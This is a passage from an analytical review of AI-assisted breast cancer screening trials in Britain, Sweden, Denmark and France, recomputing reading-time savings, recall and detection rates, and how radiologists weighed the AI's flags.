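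Warren and colleagues also suggest that surplus boxes distracted the arbitrators. The 93 overruled cases averaged 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the 0.52 average includes many women whom the AI did not flag at all, while the overruled group includes the 36 women whose only boxes were in the wrong place. Healthy women whom the AI flagged had about 1.7 boxes each, so 1.27 is not unusual for a flagged case. Surplus boxes may have mattered for the 20 women who had both correct and incorrect ones, but the pairs also did not recall 24 women who had no incorrect boxes.

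Earlier mammograms are a more convincing explanation. About 75% of the 93 women had images from the previous round, compared with roughly half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Among the 93, the pairs said these images had changed their decision for about two-thirds of the women who had them. Arbitrators, unlike the AI, can compare new images with earlier ones. This lets them dismiss many false alarms, but a slow-growing cancer may also look much the same as it did three years earlier.

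Even this explanation is incomplete, because the pairs reported such changes almost as often (60%) for all women in the AI arm who had earlier images. In a working service, arbitrators would probably have earlier images more often than they did in the study, since 86% of the women in the companion study had attended before. If they did, live arbitration might remove more of the AI's false alarms, and possibly more of its early detections too.

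The arbitrators also had to guess what the AI had detected. Its boxes were not labelled to show whether they marked a lump or calcifications, which are small calcium deposits that are usually harmless but can be a sign of cancer. A human first reader could leave a note and a diagram. Warren and colleagues suggest that the pairs may not have seen why the AI recommended a recall. That is plausible, but they did not test a version with reasons or scores, so the study cannot show whether either would have changed the decisions.

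The pairs were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. This adds little information, because readers who have just rejected an assessment are unlikely to be satisfied with it.

Of the 21 arbitrators who answered a survey at the end of the study, 15 "somewhat trusted" the AI, four trusted it moderately, one trusted it very much and one did not trust it at all. Asked when it was unreliable, 12 said that it flagged too many calcifications, and 12 mentioned women with earlier images. Six gave both answers. Their distrust was fairly specific, and the complaint about earlier images is consistent with the AI's limitations.

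Based on these explanations, Warren and colleagues propose that the AI use earlier mammograms, mark fewer irrelevant areas, name the type of abnormality and show a confidence value for each box. They also propose telling arbitrators afterwards which of the women they discussed turned out to have cancer. At present, a pair that overrules a correct flag may not find out for three years, if at all. Finally, they suggest recalling women with very high AI scores without arbitration.

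A service could also raise the AI's threshold for flagging cases. In this study, the AI's additional flags led to 1,834 more arbitrations but only ten more recalls of women with interval or next-round cancers. If the service's arbitrators behaved the same way, it could raise the threshold without losing many early detections, although the study did not test this.

The radiologist Fiona Gilbert, one of the researchers, told O'Hare that the arbitration results would help the team running EDITH, a British trial, decide what to do when the human reader considers a mammogram normal and the AI does not. EDITH compares several AI products at about 30 sites.

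### How much reading time the AI saved

Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary reads at both centres, but arbitrations rose by 142% at centre 1 and 22% at centre 2, in line with the arbitration-load formula.

| | Centre 1: human arm | Centre 1: AI arm | Centre 2: human arm | Centre 2: AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reads | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
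| Share of women sent to arbitration | 3.9% | 9.4% | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Warren and colleagues reported that the AI cut reading time by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. They did not time the arbitrations, but assumed that each one takes as much staff time as five ordinary reads. Xi and Golden repeat both percentages. Applying the same assumption to the table above gives a smaller saving.

At centre 1, ordinary double reading takes the equivalent of 46,038 + (5 × 891) = 50,493 reads. With the AI, the total is 23,019 + (5 × 2,158) = 33,809, which is 33% less. At centre 2, the total falls by 34%, from 57,956 to 38,208.

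The published percentages appear to leave the existing arbitrations out of the starting total. Dividing the 16,684 reads saved at centre 1 by the 46,038 ordinary reads alone gives 36%, and the same method gives 44% at centre 2. The omission raises the percentage more at centre 2 because that centre already had a heavy arbitration load. When existing arbitrations are included, the two centres save almost the same share of their time.

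Kelly and colleagues included existing arbitrations in the starting total and estimated a saving of 32% across the five services. A saving of about a third is therefore the better estimate if an arbitration takes as long as five reads.

That assumption comes from a British study by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson (2005), who measured an average of 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for a single read. The figure is old, and arbitration now varies from centre to centre. If two people spent those 132 seconds in discussion, the arbitration took 264 seconds of staff time, more than ten times as much as a single read.

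However, more recent evidence suggests that many of an AI's additional flags may take little time to settle. In the GEMINI study, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, about 90% of the arbitrations that the AI added took no longer than a routine read, which takes 59 seconds on average. The arbitrators dismissed cases faster than they recalled them. Pairs may need longer because both people have to be present and agree.

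The saving depends heavily on this one number:

| Staff time per arbitration | Saving at centre 1 | Saving at centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as 1 read | 46% | 46% |
| Same as 5 reads | 33% | 34% |
| Same as 10 reads | 19% | 24% |
| Same as 20 reads | 4% more time needed | 12% |

The AI would stop saving staff time only if each additional arbitration took as much staff time as about 18 reads at centre 1 (23,019 reads saved ÷ 1,267 additional arbitrations) or about 40 reads at centre 2 (22,583 ÷ 567).

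If each read takes 25 seconds, the saving in reading time would disappear only if a pair spent almost four minutes on each arbitration at centre 1, or more than eight at centre 2. Slower reads would raise both limits. The AI therefore very likely saves reading time at both centres, but the size of the saving is much less certain.

All these figures for the two centres leave out the 8.7% of women whose mammograms the AI could not process. This group includes women with breast implants, those with more or fewer than the standard four images, and those who needed repeat images for technical reasons. Two people would still have to read their mammograms. Including them changes the reduction in ordinary reads from 50% to 46%. If they need arbitration as often as other women, the overall time saving drops from about 34% to 31%. The estimate by Kelly and colleagues already includes such cases.

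A service would therefore have to run two procedures and make sure each woman's mammograms went through the right one. When Kelly and colleagues examined how British services work, eight of the nine services they interviewed used paper to track which reading step came next. The programme's software could not record the AI's results automatically. It also required a reason for every recall, and the AI does not give one. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the AI may save reading time for some staff while adding arbitrations for others.

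## How much weight Swedish and French readers gave to an AI's flag

The radiologists in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD made real recall decisions for a screening service, unlike the London arbitrators. They dismissed about 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged. The few women they recalled from this group were much more likely to have cancer than those they recalled when only one radiologist had flagged the case. The radiologists may have distrusted the AI too much, or they may have been good at picking out its correct flags.

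### A trial with three readers for each woman

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, studied 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 who attended routine screening at Capio S:t Göran, a hospital in Stockholm, between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and Lunit's AI read each woman's mammograms, and neither radiologist could see the other's opinion or the AI's.

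If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it at a consensus meeting. They might already have read the case. They could see the woman's medical history, the AI's score for the whole examination and, unlike the London arbitrators, the AI's score for each area it had marked.

All 11 of the hospital's breast radiologists took part. The trial left out women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them. The researchers set the threshold in advance using 6,625 older examinations. They chose the score at which one radiologist plus the AI would have found 2% more cancers than two radiologists.

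The trial recorded each reader's decision separately. According to its registry entry on Veeva, this let the researchers work out what would have happened without one or two of the readers. To represent AI as second reader, they combined the first radiologist's decision with the AI's and ignored the second radiologist's. A cancer counted as detected if the first radiologist or the AI had flagged it, the consensus meeting had recalled the woman, and a biopsy had confirmed it.

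| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women sent to a consensus meeting | 4,104 (7.4%) | 4,972 (8.9%) | 3,162 (5.7%) | 6,002 (10.8%) |
| Women recalled | 1,629 (2.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 861 (1.5%) | 1,716 (3.1%) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 | 1,447 |
| Cancers detected | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

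One radiologist and the AI detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250, a ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The test for noninferiority allowed a relative loss of 15%, or about 37 of the 250 cancers. The researchers chose that margin because an earlier Swedish study had found a 15% gap in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists. The result easily met this standard and narrowly passed a test for superiority.

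Subtracting one column from another shows where the 11 additional cancers came from. Leaving out the second radiologist removes 1,030 women whom only that radiologist had flagged. The consensus meetings had recalled 160 of them, of whom eight had cancer. Adding the AI brings in 1,898 women whom neither radiologist had flagged. The meetings recalled only 87 of them, of whom 19 had cancer.

The swap therefore led to 868 more consensus cases but 73 fewer recalls. Recalls fell because readers at the consensus meetings were reluctant to recall a woman when only the AI had flagged her. If they had recalled these women as often as those whom only the second radiologist had flagged, total recalls would have risen by about 8% instead of falling by 4%.

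### What the trial cannot show about a service with one radiologist fewer

Two radiologists read every mammogram in the trial, so the results for one radiologist and the AI were calculated and can't show how interval cancers would change. The hospital recalled and diagnosed the eight women whose cancers only the second radiologist had flagged. Without that radiologist, these women would not have been recalled, and some of their tumours would later have appeared as interval cancers. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that their design rules out any later comparison of interval cancer rates between the two ways of reading.

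When only the AI had flagged a case, the consensus meeting also knew that two readers had looked at the images and seen nothing suspicious. With AI as second reader, only one person would have looked. Dembrower and colleagues think this knowledge made the meetings more likely to dismiss the AI's flags, so the trial probably underestimates how many cancers the AI could help find.

The comparison group also differed slightly from ordinary double reading, because those at the meetings could see the AI's results for every case, including cases that only radiologists had flagged. They may have dismissed some of these flags because the AI score was low, and a high score may have helped them recognise a cancer.

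The figures for the AI alone need even more caution. Of the 861 women recalled after an AI flag, 774 (90%) also had a flag from at least one radiologist. If no radiologist had read the mammograms first, those at the meetings would have had to judge every AI flag without a radiologist's flag to support it, and they might have recalled fewer women with cancer.

Radiologists may also behave differently when no colleague will read the same images, perhaps flagging more cases or taking longer over each one. A trial in which every mammogram still has two human readers can't measure such changes.

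### What the consensus meetings did with each kind of flag

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) examined how the meetings treated cases depending on who had flagged them. The final column below shows the cancers found as a share of all flagged cases.

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 flagged cases |
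|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Two radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3 |

This analysis covers 54,991 women, 590 fewer than the original report. The totals imply that 513 of the missing women had a flag and 34 had cancer, so they were not typical. Many may have reported a lump when they came for screening. In Sweden, such women stay in the screening programme, and a radiologist may flag them even if their mammograms look normal.

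Nearly 1,900 flags came from the AI alone, and nearly 1,900 others each came from just one radiologist. Readers at the meetings recalled three times as many women on a lone radiologist's flag as on a lone AI flag, but found fewer than half as many cancers among them. They found one cancer for every 29 women recalled on a lone radiologist's flag, and one for every four to five recalled on a lone AI flag.

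The contrast is larger where two readers agreed. Cancer was found in 9.7% of cases flagged by the AI and one radiologist, compared with 1.4% of those flagged only by the two radiologists. Yet a smaller share of the first group was recalled after the meetings.

Cancer was uncommon (1.4%) when two radiologists saw something suspicious and the AI did not. This does not mean that agreement between radiologists is a poor sign of cancer, because the 1.4% row leaves out every woman whom the AI also flagged, and with them most of the obvious cancers. Among all 1,113 women whom both radiologists flagged, whether or not the AI did too, the meetings found 146 cancers, or 13%.

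The hospital's account of the analysis could be misread in a similar way. Capio S:t Göran announced that ten times as many cancers are found when the AI has flagged a mammogram. This figure compares the share of recalled women who had cancer in two groups, 25% in one and 2.5% in the other. The total number of cancers found rose by far less, by 4% when the AI replaced a radiologist and by 8% when it joined two. In the same article, Dembrower attributes the difference between the groups to radiologists' tendency to agree with one another because they see the same things.

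### Distrust or good selection

The high share of cancers among the women recalled on the AI's flag alone does not by itself show that readers at the meetings demanded much stronger evidence from the AI than from a colleague. That share is an average, and it can differ between the AI's flags and a colleague's even when the readers apply the same standard to both.

Suppose five of 100 flags from the AI point to something plainly suspicious and the other 95 to harmless calcifications. A sensible panel recalls the five women and finds one cancer. Suppose also that 14 of 100 flags from a radiologist are borderline and the rest are easy to dismiss. The same panel recalls those 14 women and may find no cancer. To show that the panel was biased, one would need to know how many of the women it did not recall had cancer.

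According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues accept that mistrust may not explain the low recall rate, because the mammograms that only the AI flagged may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. In all 19 cancers that only the AI flagged and the trial then found, the AI had marked the right place. But readers at the meetings were more likely to recall a woman if they could see something at the mark, so this does not show that the dismissed marks were equally accurate.

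In GEMINI, the corresponding recall rate was also low, at 4%, and 20% of the recalled women had cancer. These figures are close to the 4.6% and 22% at the Stockholm hospital. In both studies, two human readers had already cleared the women, so the arbitrators may have given weight to their colleagues' opinions, or the cancers may have been hard to see.

At least one of the cancers was dangerous. AuntMinnie shows mammograms from two women whom neither radiologist had flagged. Both had small invasive tumours. The first woman's measured 9 millimetres and had already spread to a lymph node. The second woman's measured 6 millimetres, and the AI gave her a score of 54, barely above the threshold of 53.4. With a slightly higher threshold, the AI would have sent fewer false alarms to the meetings, but it would not have flagged her.

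By a rough calculation, the consensus meetings may have overruled the AI's flag for about 29 women whose cancer appeared later. *One AI, one radiologist*, Nicholls's article in a European healthcare magazine, cites Dembrower for an estimate that ordinary double reading finds about 70% of all cancers. If that held in the trial, about 115 cancers would have appeared later, in addition to the 269 detected. Google's system flagged a quarter of interval cancers in Kelly and colleagues' British data. If Lunit's system flagged the same share, it would have flagged about 29 of the 115.

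The meetings dismissed 2,272 cases that the AI had flagged, alone or together with a radiologist. If 29 of these were cancers, the rate would be about one in 80, compared with about one in 35 among women recalled without an AI flag. On these figures, dismissing most of the AI's flags was reasonable, and some of the recalls based on radiologists' flags alone were weaker decisions. However, the estimate uses numbers from different products and countries, and the average of one in 80 could include a smaller group of women at much higher risk.

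Without the women's later diagnoses, this is guesswork. The most useful comparison would be between the 1,800 women dismissed after only the AI flagged them and the 1,595 dismissed after only a radiologist did. If the meetings held the AI to an unfairly high standard, interval cancers should be clearly more common in the first group and should appear where the AI had placed its mark.

Even then, the numbers may be too small to rule out chance. If 1% of the first group and 0.5% of the second developed interval cancers, that would be 18 women against eight.

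Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months, a period that ended in 2024. In December 2024, Dembrower expected to have results by June 2025, but the team does not appear to have published any by December 2026. Until it does, we can't tell from the trial whether readers distrusted the AI's flags or chose well among them. It is also unclear whether distrust led arbitrators in London to overrule the AI on 93 cancers. Those diagnoses are known, but a correct flag can still look unconvincing at the time.

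### When French readers did not know who had read first

One way to test for distrust is to hide the source of the flag. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues did this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or an AI from the French company Hera-MI, which employs one of the researchers. Four other radiologists were the second readers.

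Each second reader read all 220 cases. For each case, a computer randomly chose whether the first opinion came from a person or the AI, and whether the second reader would be told which. The first reader's marks always appeared as plain boxes, so their style did not reveal the source. The second reader could accept a mark, remove it or add another, and this decision was final.

The researchers judged each breast separately, which gave 1,760 second readings. The table shows how accurate the opinions were before and after the second reader's review.

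| | AI read first | A radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the first reader | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Sensitivity after the second reader | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity of the first reader | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Specificity after the second reader | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Overall accuracy after the second reader | 80.8% | 85.0% |

The AI produced many more false alarms than the radiologists. Second readers removed a good number of them, but not enough to make up for the AI's lower initial accuracy, so the final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first. Second readers also caught more cancers that the first reader had missed when that reader was a person.

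To separate the second readers' behaviour from the first reader's accuracy, Sossavi and colleagues compared cases in which the first opinion was equally right or wrong. In this comparison, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the first opinion came from the AI. The researchers conclude that second readers corrected the AI's errors more readily than those of human first readers, mainly by removing the AI's false alarms.

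Second readers' correction rate was also higher when they knew who had read first (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%). The paper's abstract attributes this to disclosing that the first reader was an AI, but the results section appears to combine AI and human first readers. The higher rate may therefore mean that readers do better when they know whose opinion they are checking, not that they become more suspicious of an AI.

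The two percentages are also hard to interpret. Sossavi and colleagues define the correction rate as the share of first-reader errors that the second reader corrected, but by their counts, second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, or 48%. The published rates are probably shares of all readings, including those where the first reader made no error.

The abstract and the results section differ on other figures too. The abstract gives the AI's own accuracy as 80.8%, but the results section gives it as 74.0% and reports 80.8% as the accuracy of the final decision after a second reader's review. The abstract's figure seems to have been copied from the wrong line, and it considerably overstates the AI's accuracy. The abstract also gives the odds ratio as 2.05 instead of 2.14, which does not affect the conclusion.

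The experiment's most useful evidence on distrust is the 13 cancers that second readers dismissed after the first reader had correctly marked them. In all 13 the first reader was the AI, but in six the second reader did not know that. Distrust of AI is therefore an unlikely reason for those six dismissals, unless the readers guessed the source from the number or position of the boxes. Most of the 13 were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. This supports the view that cancers flagged by an AI can be less obvious to people, although 13 cases from four readers are too few to confirm it.

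The setting was also far from routine screening. More than a third of the women had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in Stockholm, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. After adjusting the results to a realistic cancer rate, Sossavi and colleagues estimated that the second readers would have recalled 208 of every 1,000 women with the AI reading first, whereas Capio S:t Göran recalls fewer than 30. The study also had no arbitration step, so the second reader's response to a flag is only a rough guide to how a panel would handle a disagreement.

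### Relying on the AI too much

The French readers accepted the AI's opinion more often when the image was harder to judge. They kept 33 of its 42 false alarms about masses but removed 29 of its 46 about large calcifications, which are usually harmless and easy to recognise.

A Swedish experiment found much stronger signs of over-reliance, but mostly when the AI had not flagged anything. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used old mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists shared the double reading and consensus. They read the mammograms without AI, then again at least six weeks later with the scores and marks from Lunit's software on the screen.

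With the AI, sensitivity after consensus fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed without the AI, but missed 39 that they had previously found.

Across the two reading positions, radiologists withdrew 168 flags after seeing the AI's results and added only six. Of the withdrawn flags, 111 were for healthy women and 57 were for women with cancer. The radiologists mainly withdrew flags they were unsure about. They withdrew between 30% and 48% of the flags they had rated in the middle of a five-point scale, but only one of the 229 they had rated as definitely cancer.

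The result probably exaggerates what would happen in a screening service. The radiologists did not know how many of the women had cancer, but they seem to have sensed that there were many, because without AI they flagged a third of the healthy women, compared with 2% when the same women were originally screened. The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, so its results moved the readers back towards their normal behaviour. They also always read without AI first, so any change in their habits between the sessions would look like an effect of the AI.

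Still, the experiment shows why the timing of the AI's opinion matters. If it is on the screen during the first read, a doubtful reader may drop a correct flag, and the case may never reach arbitration. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists had to give their own opinions before seeing the AI's. If anything, the lack of an AI flag then carried too little weight at the consensus meetings. Of the women whom both radiologists but not the AI had flagged, 57% were recalled, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer.

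### After the Stockholm hospital replaced one radiologist

Capio S:t Göran made the change permanent in June 2023. Some reports name the wrong institution, including AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), which attributes the change to Karolinska Institutet, the medical university with which Dembrower and other team members are affiliated. The university's own *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023) names Capio S:t Göran as the hospital, as does the hospital itself.

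In the new procedure that Capio S:t Göran described in 2023, one radiologist and the AI independently read every mammogram. If either flags a case, at least two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman. The hospital expected the change to let one radiologist move from reading screening mammograms to more advanced diagnostic work.

In December 2024, Dembrower presented a comparison of two nine-month periods at a radiology conference. The periods are from Imaging Technology News (2024), which published Lunit's announcement of the results, and most of the figures are from AuntMinnie.

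| | Two radiologists, July 2018 to March 2019 | One radiologist and AI, July 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 16,217 | 26,629 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| Recalled | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Cancers detected | 93 | 154 |
| Cancers per 1,000, as reported | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Cancers per 1,000, calculated from the counts | 5.7 | 5.8 |

The flag and recall rates changed in the directions expected from the trial. The reported 15% rise in cancer detection is much less certain. Dividing the cancers by the examinations gives almost the same rate in both periods, and neither report explains the discrepancy. Even the difference between the reported rates, 4.8 and 5.5, could be due to chance with this many examinations.

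The published figures for the share of recalled women who had cancer also conflict. For the earlier period, AuntMinnie gives 15.3% and Imaging Technology News gives 16.9%, while the counts and recall rate in the table imply about 20%. For the later period, all three figures are between 22% and 23%. The share probably rose, but by an uncertain amount.

The two periods were more than four years apart, with the pandemic between them. The number of examinations rose by 64%, and the hospital's staff, equipment and patients may also have changed. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to say how much of any difference came from the AI.

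The figures are the first evidence on consensus meetings in a service where only one radiologist has read each case. If the trial's meetings had dismissed AI flags mainly because two radiologists had seen nothing, the live service should have recalled a larger share of its flagged cases. It recalled about 29%, compared with 31% in the trial's calculation for one radiologist and the AI. The radiologists therefore seem to have been just as selective, although the published results do not separate the AI's flags from the radiologists'.

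The hospital also reported that reading time fell by 36%. If that figure includes the consensus meetings, each meeting must have taken about as much staff time as seven ordinary reads. Dembrower said the wait for a clinical mammogram (one done outside routine screening) had fallen from five or six weeks to zero, and that radiologists no longer worked evenings and weekends to keep up.

Nicholls reports newer figures that Dembrower presented in September 2025. The recall rate had fallen by 26% since the change, and cancer detection had risen by 12%. Nicholls does not give the number of women or the periods compared, so the larger fall in recalls may reflect either more experience with the AI or a different starting point. The hospital is now considering whether the AI could read screening mammograms without a first radiologist.

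## Sending most mammograms to one radiologist in Sweden and Denmark

In MASAI, the other large Swedish trial, the AI's score did not count as a reading, so it could not send a woman's case to a consensus meeting by itself, as a flag from the AI could in ScreenTrustCAD. The score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, which was one for 92% of women. The radiologists found more cancers than under ordinary double reading, with 44% fewer reads and about as many consensus meetings. The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, introduced a similar procedure in its routine service in November 2021, while MASAI was still recruiting.

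### From risk score to decision

After a radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. If the software could not produce a score, two radiologists read the images without AI.

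The radiologist could see the score from the start, but first looked at the images without the AI's marks. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then switched the marks on and looked again. The radiologist could clear the woman, recall her, ask for better images or refer a difficult case to a two-person consensus meeting. If the score was 10, a second radiologist went through the same steps and could see the first one's decision.

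Lång and colleagues also instructed radiologists to recall women whose examinations were in the highest-scoring 1%, labelled "10H" in the worklist, unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to flag fewer mammograms when a low score suggested that cancer was unlikely, which would reduce false alarms, and to flag more when a high score suggested that it was likely, which would reduce missed cancers. ScreenTrustCAD instead hid the AI's results until both radiologists had given their opinions.

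The first report, on 39,996 women in the AI group, shows what the radiologists did at each level of risk.

| AI score | Radiologists who read | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 259 (0.9%) | 6 | 2% |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 181 (2.8%) | 30 | 17% |
| 10, except the top 1% | Two | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
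| Top 1% | Two | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 72% |
| No score | Two, without AI | 306 | 5 (1.6%) | 0 | 0% |

Radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, and one for every 14 with a score of 10. They also used information the AI did not have. About a quarter of the recalls after single reading (114 of 440) were for women who had reported symptoms, such as a lump.

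The recall instruction left much to the radiologists' judgement. They did not recall 301 of the 490 women in the top 1%, so either most of the highest scores were obvious false alarms or the radiologists interpreted "obvious" loosely. Recalling all 490 would have raised the group's recall rate from 2.2% to 2.9%. The radiologists chose well in that 72% of those they recalled had cancer, but the report came too early to show how many of the other 301 women later developed it.

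### When there is no second opinion

With single reading, a woman returns to routine screening if the radiologist sees nothing suspicious, even if the AI has marked an area. Nobody else looks at her mammograms. A case goes to a consensus meeting only if the radiologist has doubts about it, so the meeting does not catch tumours that the radiologist overlooks.

The change in MASAI was smaller than it would be in some other places, because radiologists in Skåne already chose which cases to refer rather than following an automatic rule. In Southern Denmark, every case on which the two readers disagree goes to arbitration, so single reading would remove the usual trigger for review.

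Even for women with a score of 10, the two reads were not fully independent, because the second radiologist saw the first one's decision, which makes agreement more likely.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on all the women in the trial. The table compares its counts of reads and meetings with those from the first report.

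| | AI group, 2023 report | Control group, 2023 report | AI group, 2025 report | Control group, 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 39,996 | 40,024 | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Consensus meetings | 1,584 (4.0%) | 1,576 (3.9%) | 2,023 (3.8%) | 1,958 (3.7%) |
| Reads, including meetings | 46,345 | 83,231 | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Reads per woman | 1.16 | 2.08 | 1.15 | 2.07 |

In the full trial, 48,875 women in the AI group had a single reader. At least 88% of the women in the group had their mammograms seen by only one radiologist. This minimum assumes that every consensus meeting was about a woman with a single reader.

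Lång and colleagues had worried that the number of meetings would rise, because radiologists might want to discuss the AI's marks or might feel anxious about reading alone. The number hardly changed, even though the AI group had only about half as many ordinary reads, and so about half as many opportunities to refer a case. The AI group had 3.5 meetings per 100 ordinary reads and the control group had 1.9, which suggests that radiologists in the AI group referred cases more readily.

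That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a case that both control-group readers doubted led to only one meeting. It is also unclear whether any increase came from radiologists reading alone or from the AI's marks, because the published totals combine women whose mammograms had one reader with those whose mammograms had two.

The meetings still prevented many recalls. Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the AI group, so at least 913 of its 2,023 meetings ended without a recall. In the control group, at least 931 of 1,958 meetings did.

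Because the number of meetings is stable, the saving in staff time is also more certain than with AI as second reader. The published totals are consistent with counting each meeting as two reads, one for each radiologist. If each meeting instead took as much staff time as ten reads, the saving would fall only from 44% to 38%. To cancel the saving, each of the 65 additional meetings would have to take as much staff time as about 750 reads. At the first London centre in the study by Warren and colleagues, the equivalent figure was 18 reads.

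Nobody timed the reading, so Lång and colleagues assumed a rate of 50 examinations an hour and estimated that the AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work among the first 80,000 women. Radiologists may have read more slowly than usual when they had to look twice, with and without marks, or when they knew nobody would check their decision.

### The women and the radiologists

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. Only 172 declined to take part, and the trial randomised the other 105,934. The women and the radiographers did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did.

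Sixteen breast radiologists read all the mammograms at one unit in Malmö. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group to read for, with 1 to 3 assigning the control group and 4 to 6 the AI group. This kept radiologists from choosing their own list and meant that the same people read for both groups.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. The rule excluded one of the 16 radiologists, so Lång and colleagues doubt it affected the results much. Fourteen had more than five years' experience. The rule set no minimum caseload, although one radiologist read only about 700 cases a year. Lång and colleagues say the requirements would probably need to be revised in places with less experienced readers.

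Two of the 16 radiologists were also researchers on the trial, and one of them, Kristina Lång, led it. She was the only reader who knew the first results before recruitment ended. The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, so their hopes or doubts about the AI could have affected how carefully they worked.

### More cancers found at screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, with two added years of follow-up. The table combines its figures with those of Hernström and colleagues. The interval cancer counts are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

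| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

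Radiologists found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives. The increase had been 20% in an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000.

Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase in detection grew because the radiologists became used to the AI and trusted it more. Subtracting the first report's counts from the second's gives some support for this. Among roughly the last 26,000 women, detection was about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 4.6 in the control group. However, the gap widened partly because detection fell in the control group, which more experience with AI does not readily explain. The change between the earlier and later women could also easily be due to chance.

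The additional cancers included both dangerous and less dangerous ones. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread beyond where they formed. The largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. But the AI group also had more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16 against 6), and more high-grade ductal in situ cancers (32 against 20). Each group had three low-grade ductal in situ cancers, the type most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment.

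### Interval cancers

The trial's main purpose was to test whether AI-supported screening led to more interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below the limit of 1.20, so the result met the criterion for noninferiority.

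The difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so it does not prove a reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An 18% increase would mean about one additional interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

Lund University nevertheless describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls this a clinically relevant improvement. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 millimetres or otherwise locally advanced (38 against 48), or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

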